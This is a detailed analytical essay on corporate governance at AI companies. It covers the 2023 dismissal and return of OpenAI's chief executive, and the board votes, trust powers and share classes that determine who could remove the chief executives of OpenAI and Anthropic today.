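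The directors' reluctance to explain the dismissal made it harder for others to defend them. Nadella agreed at the trial that a lack of candour would be grounds to dismiss a chief executive, but said that when he asked why they had dismissed Altman, they "never gave me a specific answer". During the weekend the company told employees that the reason was not "malfeasance" or anything related to its financial, business, safety or security practices, but a "breakdown in communications" (quoted in MacLellan, 2023, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*). The statement ruled out most of the reasons that employees might have accepted for such a drastic step.

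Murati apparently heard more of the directors' reasons than Nadella did. She told Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons", though she may not have found them sufficient. The directors may have stayed silent in public because they could not present their best evidence without exposing her as its source. Toner testified that Murati did not want to tell her team about her conversations with the directors, which supports this explanation but doesn't explain why they gave Nadella no example in private.

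Sutskever's reversal mattered mainly because it showed the staff that the co-founder who wrote the case against Altman now wanted him back. The loss of his vote mattered less. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and under the 2016 bylaws, if they still applied, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could have formed a quorum and outvoted him three to one. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. That misjudgment helps explain why the directors had so little ready to tell them.

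Sutskever's signature on the staff letter may also have affected the timing of the reversal. Overnight, Murati had told Altman that sending the letter "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. Early on Monday she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked whether it was real this time, and she said it seemed so because Sutskever had signed. By her account, the threat of mass resignation had not been enough while the four directors remained united.

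### The terms of Altman's return

Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Taylor and Summers joined, with Taylor as chair. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after the WilmerHale review. Sutskever remained an employee until around May 2024.

D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on the new board and would help supervise him. Altman also agreed to run the company without a seat on its board. These were real concessions, but the directors had given up more. Their replacements owed their appointments to an agreement that reinstated Altman, and the jury saw texts in which he and Nadella discussed possible new directors.

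Molo suggested at the trial that Altman had dictated the result. Altman answered that he had needed certain reassurances before he could come back, and that the board that fired him had appointed the new members and rehired him. Zeff's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* also quotes him as saying he almost refused because of "such a failure in governance", and that he had been willing to "run back into a burning building".

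Altman was right about the formal procedure. Under the 2016 rules, Sutskever and D'Angelo could not have reinstated him on their own at a meeting of all four directors, because two votes out of four are not a majority. At least one of Toner and McCauley had to help end her own time on the board, either by voting with them or by attending a meeting of three, where two votes were enough. The directors also had to fill the vacant seats before they left, because if all four had resigned first, the nonprofit would have had no directors and no members to elect any.

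### Could the dismissal have lasted?

A weak case against Altman does not seem to explain the reversal. Sutskever and Murati, who knew the case best, wanted him back because they feared for the company. Sutskever still confirmed his accusations under oath two years later, and Murati stood by her criticisms. The 750 signatories were not judging the evidence, since the directors had not shown it to them.

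Better evidence could still have helped the board indirectly. If the directors had had a few well-documented examples of false statements by Altman, confirmed by witnesses, they could have given them to Nadella when he asked for their reasons. Altman might have publicly rebutted any accusation in the memo that Sutskever had not checked. But the board lost the staff's support within three days without publishing any of the memo, so the memo's weakness cannot be the main reason the dismissal was reversed.

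The board's poor execution explains more of the reversal. MacLellan cites experts who criticised the board soon after the dismissal. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has served on more than 25 boards, thought a larger board with more varied experience would have handled partners and employees better. Evan Epstein, who directs a centre for business law, was astonished that the board's chair had not known about the dismissal beforehand. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a professor of management, objected to the Friday afternoon announcement because it left employees no time to discuss the news with their managers. She thought the directors might have made the right decision but then undermined their own goals. Sutskever agreed that the directors were inexperienced and said at the trial that they had received legal advice "that wasn't very good".

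Some of these mistakes were hard to avoid. Brockman chaired the board, but he was Altman's closest ally, and telling him would probably have meant telling Altman. A warning to Microsoft might have leaked, and the four directors needed all four of their votes. With a larger board, even more people would have had to keep the secret. The choice of Murati is the hardest mistake to excuse. She already knew much of the case against Altman, so asking for her firm public support would have added little risk. If she had refused, the directors would have learned before the vote that they had no successor.

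If the board's main problem was execution, fewer people would have signed the letter, and Murati's name would not have been at the top of it, if the board had secured Murati's support, given Nadella a documented example on the Friday afternoon and sent the staff a fuller explanation the same day. These steps probably would have had that effect, because Murati's criticisms of Altman would have carried weight with the people who reported to her, and Nadella would have found it harder to describe the board as "amateur city".

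It is uncertain whether the dismissal would have lasted even if the board had prepared better. The strongest evidence that it would not have is how quickly Microsoft responded. Nadella had the legal structure for a rival employer ready within a day, before he had a clear explanation of the dismissal, and he intended to keep Altman away from competitors whatever the reasons. Even a well-prepared board would have faced a popular founder with vast financial backing and colleagues whose shares might lose value without him, so some employees would almost certainly have left.

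The directors still had a choice. They could have kept Altman out by accepting the loss of most of the company, and Murati's messages suggest that for a time they meant to. After the first weekend, however, they probably could not have kept him out and also kept OpenAI intact. A better-managed dismissal would have reduced the damage from keeping him out, perhaps enough for the directors to accept it, though nothing that happened in November 2023 tests this directly.

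A later dispute at OpenAI suggests that employees' power does not depend on loyalty to the founders. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages to describe how staff made Brockman, whose return they had demanded in 2023, give way. The account begins on 1 June 2026, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post about the company's views on AI policy and politics. Forcing an executive to retreat is easier than reversing a dismissal, but a board with a case that employees found convincing might be able to count on their support.

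Employees are much weaker when management can deal with them a few at a time. Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested in a 2026 open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had abruptly fired them from its safety and alignment teams. They wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about their firing had left former colleagues afraid to speak. In 2023 the staff had acted together, led by the most senior executives and with a rival employer waiting to hire them. Few employees who want to challenge a chief executive will have either advantage.

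## Who can remove OpenAI's chief executive now

Sam Altman has been an officer of OpenAI Group, the commercial company, since October 2025, and its board can dismiss him. The company's bylaws reportedly require two-thirds of the directors who are not employees to agree. In 2023, a majority of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss him directly. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, now has no direct vote on his dismissal, but it can replace the company's directors until enough of them are willing to dismiss him.

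### The October 2025 structure

OpenAI spent much of 2025 deciding how much control the nonprofit would keep. In February, Fortune (2025) reported that executives were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board, which could help fend off an unsolicited takeover bid from Elon Musk. In May, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise". But Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, cited press reports that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could fire the new company's directors or executives.

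OpenAI had a strong financial reason to settle the matter. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), tens of billions of dollars in recent funding depended on a restructuring, and the round led by SoftBank required OpenAI to complete it by the end of the year.

The Foundation holds Class N common stock, a special class of shares that carries the right to choose OpenAI Group's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint those directors for as long as the Foundation holds the shares. Ownership stakes in OpenAI Group do not determine who sits on its board. At the closing in October, the Foundation received 26% and Microsoft roughly 27%, while employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

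The memorandum also gives the Foundation's board the power to remove directors, but does not call that power "sole". Under Delaware's default rule, only the class of stock that elects a director can remove that director without cause, so the omission would matter only if OpenAI Group's certificate gives other stockholders a vote on removal. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

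Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that the Foundation had not appointed its own chief executive by September 2026. Dismissing Altman therefore means dismissing an officer of OpenAI Group. The Foundation is a stockholder in that company, so under *Gorman v. Salamone* it must act through the company's directors unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

### The two-thirds rule

Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, firing OpenAI's chief executive takes a two-thirds majority of the company's nonemployee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This account comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk hired as an expert witness in *Musk v. Altman*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), an article in an e-commerce newsletter, summarises his analysis, which became public on 10 May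 2026, during the trial.

This account is secondhand and does not quote the bylaw, and neither OpenAI's description of its structure nor the memorandum mentions the rule. The rule's existence is still credible, because OpenAI's lawyers could easily have exposed a mistake about the company's own bylaws. Schizer was testifying for one side, but OpenAI had experts ready to answer him, including the Harvard law professor John Coates on governance, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026).

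The exact terms are less certain because Shopifreaks does not define "nonemployee". In its ordinary sense, the word covers every OpenAI Group director except Altman, including people with business ties to the company. "Independent" is stricter because the memorandum also requires independent directors to have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, though OpenAI Group's board decides who qualifies.

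Shopifreaks reports Schizer's view that Altman needed only two directors besides himself to keep his job, but that number may be wrong. When Schizer testified, OpenAI Group had seven voting directors, six of them nonemployees. If two of the six had supported Altman, the other four would have been exactly two-thirds, which normally satisfies a two-thirds requirement. Two supporters could have saved him only if the rule required more than two-thirds, or if it counted all seven directors and so required five votes. Otherwise, he needed three supporters, and either Schizer or the newsletter made a mistake.

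### Six votes out of eight

This uncertainty stopped affecting the result in July 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of BNY, were joining both boards. If nobody has left since, OpenAI Group has nine voting directors. The eight nonemployees are Vélez, Vince, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman.

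A two-thirds vote of the eight nonemployee directors takes six votes, so any three of them can block a dismissal. Six votes are also needed if the rule requires more than two-thirds of the nonemployee directors, or two-thirds of all nine directors.

The table compares the present board with earlier ones, assuming that every director attends.

| Board | Directors besides Altman | Votes for a simple majority | Votes needed to dismiss him | Allies he needs to stay |
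|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, November 2023 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI Group, May 2026 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI Group, late 2026 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

When all directors attend, the two-thirds rule requires only one more vote than a simple majority on the present board. It required no extra votes on the board of May 2026, because four was both a majority of seven and two-thirds of six. The four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also made up two-thirds of a six-member board.

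The rule matters more when directors are absent, because by default three votes can be enough for dismissal on a board of nine. If the bylaw counts all nonemployee directors in office, as Shopifreaks' wording suggests, six must vote to dismiss Altman regardless of how many attend. An absence or abstention would then have the same effect as a vote against dismissal.

The two-thirds rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023. All three of the nonprofit's nonemployee directors, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, voted to dismiss him, one more than the rule would have required. They would still have needed the vote of Ilya Sutskever, an employee, for an ordinary majority of the six directors.

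If OpenAI Group's bylaws let a simple majority of directors amend them, five directors could delete the two-thirds requirement and then dismiss Altman. Companies often protect a supermajority rule by requiring the same supermajority to change it. Shopifreaks does not report whether OpenAI did.

### How the Foundation could break a deadlock

Suppose that five of the eight nonemployee directors want to dismiss Altman and three do not. The vote at OpenAI Group fails by one. The five also sit on the Foundation's board, where they could take the following steps:

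1. They call a meeting of the Foundation's board and propose removing one of Altman's three supporters from OpenAI Group's board.
2. If the motion passes, the Foundation uses its Class N shares to remove that director. Unless OpenAI Group's certificate forbids written consents, it can do this by signing a document.
3. OpenAI Group's board votes again. It now has seven nonemployee directors, and five of seven is more than two-thirds.

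The Foundation would not need to find a replacement first. It could also remove Altman from OpenAI Group's board. He would remain chief executive until the company's directors voted to remove him, but would lose a director's right to notice of their meeting.

The difficulty is winning the vote at the Foundation. Its board appears to have eleven members, nine of whom are the voting directors of OpenAI Group. The other two, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board. If both joined the five directors, the motion would have seven of eleven votes, a simple majority. If the Foundation's own rules also required two-thirds, the motion would need eight votes and would fail by one.

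The California Attorney General's memorandum sets no threshold for this vote. If a simple majority is enough, as it was under the 2016 bylaws, the smallest group that could remove Altman over everyone else's opposition is Kolter, Christiano and four nonemployee directors of OpenAI Group. These six could first remove two of the four nonemployee directors who disagreed. Six nonemployees would remain on the company's board, and four of them would vote for dismissal, enough to meet the two-thirds rule. That rule would then protect Altman only from a board majority that did not also control the Foundation.

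The procedure would be hard to keep secret from Altman. As a director of the Foundation, he would normally receive notice of its board meeting, and a written consent would need his signature. The other directors could keep the plan from him only if they had already given the power to a committee that excluded him.

### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation would be a more independent check if different people ran it. Nine of its eleven directors also govern OpenAI Group, and Taylor chairs both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). If the company's directors support Altman, the Foundation is unlikely to overrule them, because most of the same people would have to change their minds. The overlap makes it easier to remove him mainly when a majority already wants him out but lacks the sixth vote, because that majority would not have to persuade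 a separate group of charity directors.

OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that its mission and commercial success advance together. Critics see conflicting loyalties. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Such ties might make a director more reluctant to risk disrupting OpenAI by removing its chief executive, though a large customer also has reason to want a chief executive it can trust.

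Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group at close to $200 billion. If dismissing the chief executive cut the Group's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could otherwise spend on its charitable purposes. Even a Foundation director with no personal interest in profit would have to take that into account.

A Foundation majority might also struggle to investigate the chief executive. The same review found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to reasonable help from OpenAI Group's employees, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if it and OpenAI Group disagree. But those employees work for Altman. The directors had a similar problem in 2023, when they relied on screenshots from one of his executives.

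### What the attorneys general secured

California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for what Not For Private Gain counts as twenty concessions, set out in California's memorandum and a separate statement from Delaware. The memorandum contains no term on appointing or dismissing the chief executive, and the group's discussion of the two documents points to none in Delaware's statement. Several terms affect the people who would decide:

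- A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its nominating, pay and audit committees.
- Kolter and at least one other Foundation director must stay off the company's board.
- The company needs the Foundation's approval to create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares, or to change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N shares.
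- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a headquarters move out of the state.

None of these terms would delay a dismissal. Directors with enough votes could remove Altman without first notifying California's attorney general.

OpenAI had a year to find the second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, and the Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, a month before the deadline. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) to serve only there, and OpenAI had described an existing director leaving the company's board. Christiano was a newcomer, so every nonemployee on OpenAI Group's board kept their seat. The appointment still gives the Foundation another vote from outside the company's board.

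Under one concession, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Directors who wanted to dismiss a chief executive for hiding a safety failure could argue that this rule covered their vote and required them to ignore any fall in the share price. The argument would be weaker if they had only lost trust in him, which is the reason WilmerHale gave for the 2023 dismissal. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain.

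The attorneys general also preserved a way to restrain the chief executive without dismissing him. Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule him and halt the release. Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. His testimony is evidence that the Foundation uses some of its powers, though delaying a product is much less divisive than removing the chief executive.

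### Musk's attempt to have a court remove Altman

Musk asked a federal court to remove Altman, which neither board had done. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), filed on 7 April, his lawyers sought an order removing Altman from the nonprofit's board and both Altman and Greg Brockman as officers of the commercial company. They argued that courts commonly remove a charity's leaders who fail to protect its mission. OpenAI objected that the request raised many new issues just weeks before the trial, according to Perlman (2026), in *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*.

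Musk lost on 18 May because he had sued too late, a result The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as essentially a technicality, so the court never decided whether Altman should be removed. Schizer had testified about directors' independence and boards' relations with chief executives, but the verdict did not depend on his testimony. The October 2025 structure and the two-thirds rule therefore remain in place, and no court has ruled on whether they are sound. Unless an appeal revives Musk's claims, the case will have affected Altman's job security mainly by making the rule public.

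A state attorney general could still bring a case. California's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided OpenAI's information was accurate, but expressly reserved all other rights.

### Protection or entrenchment

OpenAI does not appear to have explained the two-thirds rule publicly. Defenders of the rule could point to November 2023, when four directors acted on evidence they had not fully checked and nearly destroyed the organisation. Six votes are harder to assemble in secret than four. The rule also prevents a few directors from acting at a poorly attended meeting, and it excludes employees, who may depend on the chief executive or want his job.

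But the rule, as reported, does not require the steps that WilmerHale criticised the board for omitting in 2023: an inquiry, a hearing for the chief executive and a warning to investors. Six directors could therefore dismiss Altman as abruptly as four did then.

The rule arguably entrenches Altman, because three outside directors can now keep him in office when five want him gone. Without it, he would need four. Shopifreaks presents the change as entrenchment and notes that most governance organisations view supermajority voting that way. In support, it reports that just over a third of S&P 500 companies used supermajority rules in 2024. This is weak evidence here because such figures usually concern votes by stockholders, while OpenAI's rule governs a vote by directors.

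Moving the decision from the nonprofit's board to the company's may protect Altman more than the extra vote does. OpenAI Group's directors must weigh stockholders' interests on most questions, which the charity directors who dismissed him in 2023 did not have to do. A Foundation majority that disagrees with the company's directors has to change the board before it can change the chief executive. Altman's protection also depends on who the directors are. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" and described new board members who were pressing the company harder for investor returns. Those members could turn against Altman if returns disappointed, and directors who lost patience with his spending might find a sixth vote more easily than directors who distrusted him on safety.

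### What a stock market listing might change

Dina reports that OpenAI is considering a listing as soon as 2027. Buying shares would not by itself give public investors a say in who runs the company. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group generally needs the Foundation's approval to issue new shares that vote on directors. Public stockholders might own most of the company and still be unable to replace the board over its decision to keep or dismiss the chief executive.

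The Foundation could give up this control voluntarily. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether it ever gives up the Class N shares, and nine of the board's eleven members would also be directors of the company going public. California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice, which would give the state time to object or sue but not the power to veto. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its power over directors after a listing, and that the Safety and Security Committee will keep its contractual rights.

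If the Foundation keeps its power to remove the chief executive, investors may want to know how it would use it. An abrupt dismissal would affect the savings of people who, unlike the early investors, never agreed to put the mission first. Public buyers would receive a prospectus with warnings about the Foundation's control, and could sell their shares within minutes of an announcement.

A public listing should at least reveal the exact terms of the two-thirds rule, because companies that register shares for sale to the American public ordinarily file their certificate of incorporation and bylaws with the prospectus. Those documents would show who counts as a nonemployee, whether absent directors count, and how many votes it takes to change the rule. They might not include the Foundation's own bylaws, which determine whether six of its eleven directors are enough to overcome a block.

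## Who can remove Anthropic's chief executive

Four votes on Anthropic's seven-seat board are probably enough to dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a director. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the directors. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, but they can replace directors who refuse to. In October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, so its directors had three votes, one fewer than the number probably needed. Anthropic's founders and employees can reportedly overrule the trust if they act together.

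### Who elects the board

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock. Class A and Class N shares carry a claim on profits, and the other three classes exist only to allocate votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
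| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic planned to issue the founders' Class F share immediately before the offering closed, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November.

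The general vote elects three directors. The Class F share carries a majority of that vote, so any four of the seven founders can choose all three by agreeing how to vote the share. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair, are both founders, so they need two more to control it. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class A holders decide, because the share's votes then split in the same proportions as theirs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

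The trust's control of the board is recent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and a majority later, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

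*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held the board seats shortly before the listing. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Holders of common stock had elected the two Amodeis, and holders of preferred stock, the kind that start-up investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi.

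The listing made Razavi's seat safer for Amodei. Outside investors used to fill it, and their director might have joined the trust's directors against him. The founders' share now controls that seat and two others. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before.

### How a dismissal would proceed

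Like OpenAI's Foundation, the trust is a stockholder and must act through the board unless the certificate provides otherwise. Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Under Delaware's default rules, a dismissal would take these steps:

1. A director proposes it at a regular board meeting, or someone calls a special meeting and notifies every director. Anthropic's bylaws determine who can call one. Daniela Amodei, as chair, probably can. Many companies also let their lead independent director do so, and at Anthropic that is Hastings.
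2. The directors vote. At least four must attend, and a majority of those present must agree.
3. The board appoints a successor, at the same meeting if it has one ready.
4. Dario Amodei loses his authority as chief executive but keeps his seat on the board. Only the general stockholder vote, in which the founders have a majority, can remove him as a director without cause.

Nobody appears to have reported a clause like OpenAI's two-thirds rule that protects Anthropic's chief executive. If the bylaws required the votes of two-thirds of all seven directors, five would have to agree to dismiss Amodei, so the trust's four directors would also need the vote of one whom the founders elect.

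A contract could also protect the chief executive. Since 2024, Delaware has allowed companies to promise a stockholder a veto over decisions such as removing him, and the founders' company is a stockholder. Anthropic would normally have to disclose such an important promise to people buying its shares.

The trust's directors could probably keep a plan to remove Amodei secret as long as they did not lie about it. Amodei would have a weaker claim to a warning than Adlerstein, who held enough votes to change the board in time. Even with the support of the founders' 50.1%, Amodei could not remove the trust's directors without cause, because only the holder of the Class T share can do that. He would have to argue that the founders and employees could have overruled the trust in time if he had been warned.

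### With all seven seats filled

If the trust fills its empty seat, its four directors could dismiss Amodei by voting together, even if the other three directors voted against. The three could not block the meeting by staying away, because the other four would be a quorum. If only those four attended, three votes would be enough.

When all seven directors attend, the trust's four directors can remove Amodei on their own only if all four vote to do so. If one voted against removal or abstained, the motion would have only three votes and would fail.

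The directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might well disagree with one another about removing the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because they owe their duties to the company and are not the trust's delegates. A director could share any worries the trustees had about Amodei and still conclude that dismissing him would do more harm than keeping him.

### With one trust seat empty

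If Kreps's seat is still empty, the trust has three directors and the founders' share controls the other three seats. A vote along those lines would tie three to three, and Amodei would keep his job because a motion needs a majority of the directors present.

The table shows how attendance changes the result if Anthropic follows Delaware's default rules, all the trust's directors vote for dismissal, and everyone else who votes is against it.

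| Directors in office | Who attends | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All seven | 4 | Passes 4–3 |
| 7 | Only the trust's four | 3 | Passes 4–0 |
| 6 | All six | 4 | Fails 3–3 |
| 6 | All six, but Amodei abstains | 4 | Fails with 3 votes to 2 |
| 6 | Everyone except Amodei | 3 | Passes 3–2 |
| 6 | Only the trust's three | – | No quorum |

Amodei could therefore keep his job by attending the meeting, even if he accepted that he had a conflict of interest and did not vote. Three votes to two is not enough to remove him when six directors are present. The other directors could ask him to leave the meeting, as Allegro's directors asked Klaassen, but he would have good reason to stay.

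According to loops, the certificate in force before the listing also let the chief executive break ties on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. A vote on his own dismissal would be a clear conflict, so he probably could not have used this power to keep his job. Even without it, a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed.

The casting vote could have helped Amodei indirectly. If the certificate let the board amend the bylaws, he and two allies could have proposed a bylaw requiring five votes to dismiss a chief executive. If the directors had then split three to three, he could have passed it with his casting vote, unless his interest in keeping his job counted as a conflict there too.

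It is unclear whether this power survived the listing. Anthropic adopted a new certificate to create the founders' share, and the casting vote continues only if that certificate also provides for it.

The trustees can solve the problem by filling the vacant seat. The trust's three directors may also be able to fill it themselves, because Delaware law by default lets directors elected by a class of stock fill vacancies among that class's seats. In that case, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan could appoint a fourth director and dismiss Amodei by four votes to three. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If that seat is the vacant one, filling it could take longer. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor to Kreps.

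### If the trust's directors refuse

If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei but two of their four directors and the other three board members still supported him, a motion to dismiss him would fail by five votes to two. The trustees could then remove their two dissenting directors, elect replacements and wait for the board to vote again. As the only holder of Class T stock, the trust could make these changes by signing a document, unless the certificate of incorporation requires a meeting.

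Amodei is not a trustee, so the trustees could discuss all this without him. At OpenAI, by contrast, Altman sits on the Foundation's board.

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, according to Zinner. If they elect and remove directors in the same way, three trustees with no shares in Anthropic could change the majority of its board, and through the board, the chief executive. Three votes would be enough whether four or all five trustees are in office. Investors expected the company to be worth about $1.5 trillion.

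The trustees could not order the directors they appoint to dismiss Amodei, because Delaware law requires directors to use their own judgment. If a trustee made someone promise to vote for dismissal before appointing them, Amodei would have a good argument in court. The trustees would have to pick people whose views they trusted and accept that those people might change their minds after hearing from management.

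The trustees would also need to know enough to act. Under the earlier certificate, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else. Such notice would give the trustees time to respond to a few major decisions, but it would not reveal whether Amodei was misleading the board. The trustees would have to learn that from directors and employees willing to talk to them.

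### How the founders and employees could overrule the trust

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they keep the Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. The employees would presumably do this through their Class E shares, which Popular AI says carry votes on specified protections. Mowshowitz's summary gives no threshold for overruling the trust.

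Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. An earlier certificate, quoted in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, contained thresholds that may have governed such a decision. It required either separate support from the founders' shares and from two groups of preferred stock, or 85% of the general voting power, not counting the trust's shares.

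Anthropic later amended that certificate, and loops found no clause in the September 2026 version that let other stockholders override the trust. Stockholders could convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public.

If founders and employees have to amend the certificate to override the trust, Delaware law requires the board to approve the change first, and the trust's four directors could refuse. The board may have no say if the trust agreement itself gives founders and employees the power to override the trust. They could then respond to Amodei's dismissal by ending the trust's control of the board, electing new directors and having them rehire him.

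At OpenAI in 2023, the staff had no vote and had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees might be able to reverse a dismissal legally and without resigning, but they and the founders would both have to agree. An override would therefore be much less likely if the board had persuaded either group that the dismissal was right.

Anthropic's investors have less formal power than its employees. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution, but both hold non-voting Class N shares. Google also supplies computing capacity and has promised more financing. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights their shares do not, such as control over when Anthropic can draw on financing, but cautions that this is not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments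 due in the year after September 2026. If the board dismissed Amodei, it would need to reassure the suppliers quickly, which OpenAI's directors failed to do with Microsoft.

### After the founders leave

The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at Anthropic. Class A holders would then elect three directors without being outvoted, and the trust would still elect four. Lichtenberg notes that the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share lapses.

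At that point, the directors will also divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Companies used to adopt staggered terms like these to make hostile takeovers harder, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one annual meeting.

Staggered terms for directors could also make it harder to dismiss a chief executive. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, stockholders would then need cause to remove a director, and supporting the chief executive would not count as cause. If each group includes one Class A director, public investors could replace only one Class A director a year.

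The same rule could weaken the trust. A director elected by the trust might, soon after starting a three-year term, cast the deciding vote to keep a chief executive whom the trustees want to remove. If the trustees needed cause to remove that director, they might have to wait almost three years to choose a replacement. They would not have to wait if the certificate lets them remove directors without cause despite the staggered terms. Anthropic's filing describes the trust as "generally" able to remove the directors it elects, so the company may well have written such an exception. Whether it did will determine how much the trust can do about a chief executive once the founders have gone.

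### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic created the trust so that directors would answer to someone other than investors at "key junctures", when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company.

At an ordinary company, directors who dismissed a successful chief executive for the public's benefit could expect angry stockholders to vote them out. At Anthropic, stockholders cannot vote out the trust's four directors. The trustees can, but they have no money at stake. This gives those directors some protection if they put safety ahead of the share price, though the trustees could also remove them for failing to do so.

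The arrangement depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that it was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier thought this might help preserve Anthropic's mission but might also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

Trustees now choose their fellow trustees and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of new appointments. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, so she has a chance to object before a new trustee joins, though the notice requirement does not include a veto. Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve the committee for independent directors, but Anthropic qualifies for an exemption because the trust controls the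 board.

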